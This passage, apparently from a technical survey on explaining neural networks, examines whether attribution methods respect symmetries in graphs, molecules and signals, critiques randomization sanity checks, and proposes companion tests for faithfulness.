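A simplified version for the chain $u$–$v$–$w$ shows why the result can be asymmetric. Suppose the edges have weights $m_1$ and $m_2$, the probability of the predicted class is $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, and the size penalty is $0.5\,(m_1+m_2)$. The loss is then

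$$L=-\log\big[1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)\big]+0.5\,(m_1+m_2).$$

| Weights | Loss |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.000 |
| (0.586, 0.586), the best equal weights | 0.774 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 |

Swapping the two edges' weights doesn't change the loss, but the loss is lowest when one edge has all the weight. If gradient descent starts from exactly equal weights, they stay equal, because an invariant loss has an equivariant gradient. But implementations usually start from random weights, and near the best equal weights even a small difference grows, so the starting weights determine which edge appears in the explanation.

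Xu and colleagues found that, in the MUTAG molecule where GNNExplainer was most uneven, it gave two interchangeable nitro groups total scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the network's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were bit-for-bit identical. Choosing a budget that fits whole orbits does not help in such cases, because the edges within an orbit no longer have equal scores. For budgets of 2 to 8, GNNExplainer's explanations split an orbit in 75% to 87% of the MUTAG molecules tested, compared with 38% to 70% for Integrated Gradients.

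If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, GNNExplainer is equivariant in expectation, like Gradient SHAP. Averaging the masks from many runs should therefore restore the ties between equivalent edges. It would also reduce other variation between runs, which seems to be the larger problem. Among pairs of runs that gave different explanations, only 0.4% differed by a switch between equivalent sets of edges.

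Ying and colleagues avoided plain gradients because on graphs a gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, they report accuracy up to 43.0% higher than alternative methods. But such benchmarks can hide the tie problem. One popular pattern is a "house", a square with a triangular roof, whose only symmetry is left–right reflection. The program that generates the graphs breaks this symmetry by attaching the house to the rest of the graph at a corner that the reflection moves. Xu and colleagues restored the symmetry by attaching the house at the tip of its roof.

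PGExplainer trains a small network to predict an edge's weight from the activations of its two end nodes, concatenated in order of node number. Renumbering the nodes can reverse this order and change the weight. For example, if the small network computes $2a+b$ from the activations $a$ and $b$, an edge whose end nodes have activations 1 and 3 gets a weight of 5 in one order and 7 in the other.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work for this defect, but they measured almost no asymmetry for PGExplainer, and exactly 0 on MUTAG, probably because they added the weights for the two directions of each edge. In the example, the sum is 12 whatever the numbering. If only one direction is used, the result can still depend on the numbering.

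### Reporting whole orbits

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose giving up minimality. Their procedure computes the edge orbits, ranks them by average score and adds whole orbits to the explanation until it contains at least $k$ edges. For dinitrobenzene with $k = 5$, it returns six edges: the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds and the two bonds that connect the nitro groups to the ring.

On MUTAG, this added only 0.43 edges to the explanation on average. The computation took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule and needed no further runs of the network. It reduced the share of molecule and budget combinations with split orbits from 83.8% to zero. Xu and colleagues elsewhere give 43.2% for MUTAG with budgets from 1 to 20, so the 83.8% probably refers to other methods or budgets. Deleting the reported edges lowered the network's raw score for the predicted class by 5.1425, compared with 5.1312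 for ordinary top-k explanations. This slight increase is expected because the explanations contain more edges.

The added length can be much greater on other graphs. If a hub has 50 identical neighbours and no other connections, its 50 edges form a single orbit, so a budget of 5 edges produces an explanation with 50. It is then better to describe the orbit in words, such as "any of 50 interchangeable edges". Similarly, an explanation can show a single nitro group if it states that the other would have served equally well.

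The procedure ranks orbits by their average score, which also evens out GNNExplainer's scores within each orbit. The nitro groups with scores of 3.515 and 1.198 would each count as 2.357. This is equivalent to averaging the scores over the graph's automorphism group.

However, reporting whole orbits guarantees only the automorphism condition. If two orbits have the same average score, their order can still depend on the numbering. In the dinitrobenzene example, both ring orbits score 0.2. With a budget of 8, the procedure reports eight edges if it takes the orbit of two first and ten if it takes the orbit of four first. Both explanations respect the automorphisms, but renumbering the atoms could change one into the other. Including all the orbits that tie at the threshold would remove this dependence on the numbering but make the explanation longer.

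Thresholding the scores, as the original GNNExplainer code does, is simpler than computing orbits. With an equivariant method, a threshold keeps or drops tied edges together, apart from rounding errors. The number of edges in the explanation then varies from graph to graph.

### Molecules in three dimensions

Many networks for molecules also take the positions of the atoms as input. If a network's predictions do not depend on the molecule's orientation, the explanation's scores for the atoms should not depend on it either.

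Atom positions also affect which atoms are interchangeable. In a three-dimensional input, swapping the two nitro groups of dinitrobenzene is a symmetry only if a rotation or reflection moves every atom exactly to its counterpart's position. If one group is slightly twisted relative to the ring, the two groups can get slightly different scores. A top-k explanation then selects the same group however the atoms are numbered, but only because of a small distortion that may have no chemical significance.

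*On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EquiGX, a method for explaining spherical equivariant networks. The internal activations of these networks include vectors and other quantities that rotate with the input molecule. EquiGX extends the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation to the layers of these networks and shows how positions and other geometric features contribute to the prediction.

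The rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework from 2015. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it, the framework treats the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron as a function of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below and approximates it near a reference point $\tilde a$:

$$R_k(a)\approx R_k(\tilde a)+\sum_j\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}(\tilde a)\,(a_j-\tilde a_j).$$

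Each term of the sum is the share of its relevance that neuron $k$ passes to neuron $j$, and these shares add up to the relevance of $j$.

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) had already used relevance propagation in ordinary graph networks to score walks, the routes along which information passes from node to node. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) applies such walks to neural network potentials, which predict the energy of molecular systems. Walks can also tie. In the chain $u$–$v$–$w$, the walks $u\to v\to w$ and $w\to v\to u$ are interchangeable, so a list of the most relevant walks may have to include one and omit the other.

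Ling and colleagues tested EquiGX on synthetic and real-world datasets and report that it identifies the critical geometric structures and outperforms other methods. These results are evidence of accuracy, but Xu and colleagues point out that the work does not show that the explanations themselves are equivariant.

An equivariant network does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with the inner product of two points $p$ and $q$, a rule that holds $q$ fixed and uses zero as the reference point gives the coordinates of $p$ their Input×Gradient scores. These scores change from (1, 0) to (−0.12, 1.12) under the rotation, but their sum stays the same. A rule that sums the scores of each vector's coordinates therefore gives a result that does not change under rotation.

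But several relevance propagation rules treat positive and negative shares differently. A rule that counted only the positive shares would give $p$ a relevance of 1 before the rotation and 1.12 after. To prove that a method is invariant under rotation, one would therefore have to show that each of its rules treats each vector as a whole and that the reference points rotate with the molecule.

For three-dimensional molecules, *RISE* (2025) extracts subgraphs based on a radius of influence. Invariance is easier to achieve this way because distances do not change under rotation, but a subgraph of limited size can still include one of two interchangeable groups and leave out the other.

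## What a high score shows about faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network arrives at its output. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a faithful explanation of an invariant network must respect the network's symmetry, because the network does not distinguish an input from its transformed copy. This argument holds with an added premise about the explanation method. However, an explanation can respect the symmetry perfectly without being faithful, since it may not depend on the network at all.

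### The missing premise

Two inputs can have equal outputs without needing matching explanations. The network $x_1+x_2$ outputs 4 at both (3, 1) and (0, 4), but nobody expects the two explanations to match. An argument for matching explanations has to use the invariance of the whole function and an assumption about how the explanation depends on that function. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention this dependence in a footnote but leave the network out of their notation because it is fixed.

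If $e(f,x)$ again stands for the explanation of network $f$ at input $x$, the missing premise is

$$e(f\circ\rho^{-1},\,\rho x)=\rho\,e(f,x).$$

This is the functional anonymity condition from earlier, written for the inverse symmetry. The network $f\circ\rho^{-1}$ processes a shifted heartbeat exactly as $f$ processes the original, so a method that treats all positions alike should give the same scores, shifted to match. If $f$ is invariant, the two networks are the same, and the condition becomes equivariance.

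So if equivariance fails on an exactly invariant network, the premise is false for the method as it was run. The cause is usually a setting or random draw that the symmetry does not preserve, such as a baseline with a spike or a fixed grid of occlusion windows. Methods that use the network's internals can also fail because $f\circ\rho^{-1}$ and $f$ compute the same function by different formulas, as in the DeepLIFT example. The premise is stricter for rotations that mix coordinates, because the method must also not favor any coordinate axis.

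A low score also limits how accurate the explanations can be. Suppose that a correct attribution exists for every input and is equivariant, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between $e(\rho x)$ and $\rho\,e(x)$. For an orthogonal representation, at least one of the two attributions $e(x)$ and $e(\rho x)$ then has a similarity of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

with the correct one. The reason is that the angle between $e(\rho x)$ and $\rho\,e(x)$ cannot exceed the sum of their angles to the correct attribution, so one of those angles is at least half as large. For the worst of the five clothing pictures explained with Gradient SHAP, $s$ was 0.06, so at least one of its two heat maps has a similarity of 0.73 or less with any correct equivariant map. If $s=1$, the limit is 1, which excludes nothing. There is no corresponding lower limit, so a perfect score does not guarantee any accuracy.

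### Perfect scores without the network

A method that gives every feature the same score has an equivariance score of 1 under all reorderings. An example-based method that always lists the same five training heartbeats has an invariance score of 1. Both methods are obviously useless, but some useless explanations are harder to recognize.

A simple edge detector for signals scores each entry by its absolute difference from its left-hand neighbour. It is exactly equivariant under cyclic shifts. For example, it gives (1, 1, 2) for (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1) for the shifted signal (0, 1, 2). But its scores don't depend on what the network computes. If the network computes $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$, the detector's highest score for (1, 2, 0) goes to the third entry, whose value is zero and which Integrated Gradients gives no credit.

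Edge detectors for images work on the same principle. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared their output with attribution heat maps and found a striking resemblance for some attribution methods. But an edge-like map is not necessarily wrong. They also found that the gradient maps of an untrained network with one convolution, a nonlinearity and a sum over all positions look like edges.

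The filter that subtracts the left-hand neighbour shows why. With negative results set to zero and the rest added up, the signal (0, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) gives 5, and the gradient is (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The gradient marks only the sudden rise, because the slow decline never activates the filter. It is both correct and equivariant. Testing whether a map describes the network or only the picture requires changing the network.

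### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that do this. The first compares a trained network's explanations with those it produces after some or all of its weights are randomized. The main version starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at a time towards the input. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. If heat maps of CT scans stay the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

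The tests covered an ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. When the weights changed, the gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their average gradients, changed substantially and passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. It also looked the most stable in most columns of Tětková and Hansen's comparison, so a method can score high on stability even when its explanations hardly depend on the network's weights.

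For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar and a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, but when signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Part of the similarity comes from black pixels, which score zero under a zero baseline whatever the weights are. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly make the same point about signs to defend Integrated Gradients.

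The choice of task matters as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a digit is the only thing in a picture, a correct map and a random network's map will both highlight it, so their similarity reveals little about the method. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as classifying pictures made of two ImageNet photographs, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, the maps from both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation changed with the network and highlighted the right object. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, a kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues distrust. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the network, but they suspect this requirement is too weak to distinguish between methods.

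Binder and colleagues go further and show that the test can reward noise. A common measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps seem to depend strongly on the weights.

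Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should not change completely when weights are randomized, because random weights still pass on the differences between strong and weak activations in the layers below. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but one group's are ten times as strong. If the strong group's contribution under random weights is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful explanation should reflect this.

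Their experiments show that ranking methods by the randomization test can be misleading. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the network's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether an explanation depends on the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

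Researchers continue to use the tests, sometimes to support stronger claims. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low similarity after randomization and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion does not follow, because random noise would also produce a low similarity.

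Randomization tests and equivariance scores measure unrelated properties. The heartbeat network is invariant because of its architecture, so it stays exactly invariant even when all its weights are random. Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline therefore has an equivariance score of 1 on the untrained network too.

### When a faithful answer is not equivariant

Equivariance is not always necessary for faithfulness either. Suppose someone asks what accounts for the difference in the output of the network $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$ between the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The output rises from 0 to 2, and only the second entry differs, so that entry must get all the credit. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (1, 0, 0) gives this answer, (0, 2, 0).

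If the second input shifts to (0, 1, 2) and the baseline stays fixed, all three entries differ from the baseline. Such shifts lowered the equivariance score to 0.667 in the earlier example, but the premise fails there because the baseline did not shift with the input. The attributions before and after a shift therefore explain different comparisons between input and baseline.

One reply is that users seldom mean to ask such a question. Someone who asks why a network calls a heartbeat abnormal has usually not chosen a reference recording, and may not know that the software uses one. Even a doctor who deliberately compares a patient's heartbeat with last year's does not care at which time step each recording starts. An attribution that depends on the starting time step gives information about the recording equipment, which the doctor did not ask about.

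The reply is right when the baseline is a software default or a random training example, or when positions in the two inputs correspond only by accident. But if the user chose the baseline and the positions correspond, the objection is right. For example, if the baseline for a fixed security camera is a picture of the empty street, an attribution can show which new objects changed the output. Moving only one of the pictures would misalign every building. In such cases, one should transform both pictures together when computing the equivariance score.

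Short explanations of graphs are another exception, because a list of edges may have to include one of two interchangeable sets of edges and omit the other. The edges it includes can still be correct.

### Is robustness a virtue?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be stable at all, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that different works call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity, and that the properties an explanation needs depend on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that explanations should be robust to small changes in the input, because a single heat map may be too brittle and create a false sense of understanding.

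Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, traces the disagreement to the often unstated question of how far explanations should reflect real patterns in the data or the world. Hancox-Li argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that one wants to find such patterns, and that explanations without it are a moral hazard in some contexts.

For an exactly invariant network, this question makes little difference to equivariance, because the network itself has the symmetry. It matters a great deal for other networks, such as the earlier $3x_1+x_2$. Someone using this network to study a world in which both quantities matter equally may prefer the averaged gradient, but an auditor of the network needs the original gradient.

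Stability under small input changes can conflict with faithfulness even if the network is exactly invariant. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has the gradient (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). This gradient is equivariant under swapping the entries, but it changes sharply between two nearby inputs. A more stable method might return (0.5, 0.5) for both, but that would be wrong, because slightly increasing the smaller entry has no effect on the output.

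A similar conflict arises when the explanation is a simpler model that approximates the network over many inputs. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, look for the explanation with the highest fidelity under the worst of a set of perturbations. Suppose the network computes $|x|$ and the data are 0 and 1. The line $x$ fits both points exactly but is off by 2 at −1. The constant 0.5 is off by 0.5 at all three points, so it is more robust but less accurate on the original data.

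On an exactly invariant network, attributions can be made equivariant without sacrificing faithfulness, provided the faithfulness test treats all positions alike. One can take the most faithful attribution for one input in each orbit and transform it along with the input to get the attributions for the others. The result is equivariant, and every attribution is as faithful as the one it came from. The exceptions are inputs that some symmetry leaves unchanged, where equivariance forces interchangeable features to have the same score.

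If the network is only approximately invariant, a low score may be correct. Jiao and colleagues note that a network may rely on a different part of a picture after a flip or rotation while still predicting the same class, and that a faithful attribution should show this. They therefore want the network to be consistent and the explanation to be faithful to it. Their training improved stability along with the deletion and insertion scores, whereas averaging only the explanations, in *Playing the Network Backward*, worsened pixel-flipping results.

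Crabbé and van der Schaar do not present their scores as a complete evaluation. In their discussion of limitations, they write that robustness has several complementary dimensions and that their work adds one. They are less cautious in their flowchart for practitioners, which ends as soon as the score is about 1, so an edge detector would reach the end at the first step.

### Companion checks

Three further checks detect most of the unfaithful explanations that get a perfect equivariance score. The table shows their results for the network $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$ at the input (1, 2, 0), where the output is 2. The deletion test sets the highest-scoring input entry to zero, breaking ties at random.

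| Explanation | Scores | Equivariance score | Changes if the network changes? | Same in repeated runs? | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Constant map | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | no | yes | 0.67 on average |
| Edge detector | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | no | yes | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients with the sign reversed | (−1, −1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
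| Random noise with mean zero | varies | 0 on average | yes, by chance | no | 0.67 on average |

The reversed sign is a realistic mistake. In a two-class network the probabilities add up to 1, so explaining the wrong class reverses the sign of every score in the explanation. Neither the equivariance score nor the randomization test can detect this mistake.

Repeated runs on the same input should come first, with enough samples for the runs to agree, because noise distorts the results of the other tests. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) evaluates LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP for both stability and the number of samples they need.

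The next check is to randomize the network's weights, confirm that its outputs have changed, and compare the explanations from before and after with their signs intact. If they are about as similar as explanations from repeated runs on the trained network, the method does not depend on the weights and should be rejected. A larger change is not a reason to prefer one method over another.

The deletion test should compare the explanation with a random ranking of the features. Its results depend on what replaces the deleted features, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce implausible inputs, so at least two replacements are worth trying, such as zeros and a blurred version of the input. If the network is exactly invariant and both the explanation and the replacement transform with the input, the test gives the same result for every transformed copy, apart from ties in the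 ranking, so testing one copy is enough. If an exactly invariant network gives different results for two copies and ties are not the cause, the explanation or the replacement does not transform with the input.

A deletion test cannot replace a randomization test. For the network that detects sudden rises, the edge detector gives its highest score to the second entry of (0, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1), the only entry whose deletion lowers the output. The edge detector passes the deletion test because the network happens to respond to an edge.

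Example-based and concept-based explanations need different versions of the deletion test. For an example-based explanation, one can remove the highest-scoring training examples, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing random examples. For a concept classifier, one can measure accuracy on unseen labelled inputs, including transformed copies. A classifier that always answers "present" is perfectly invariant but only 50% accurate on a balanced test set.
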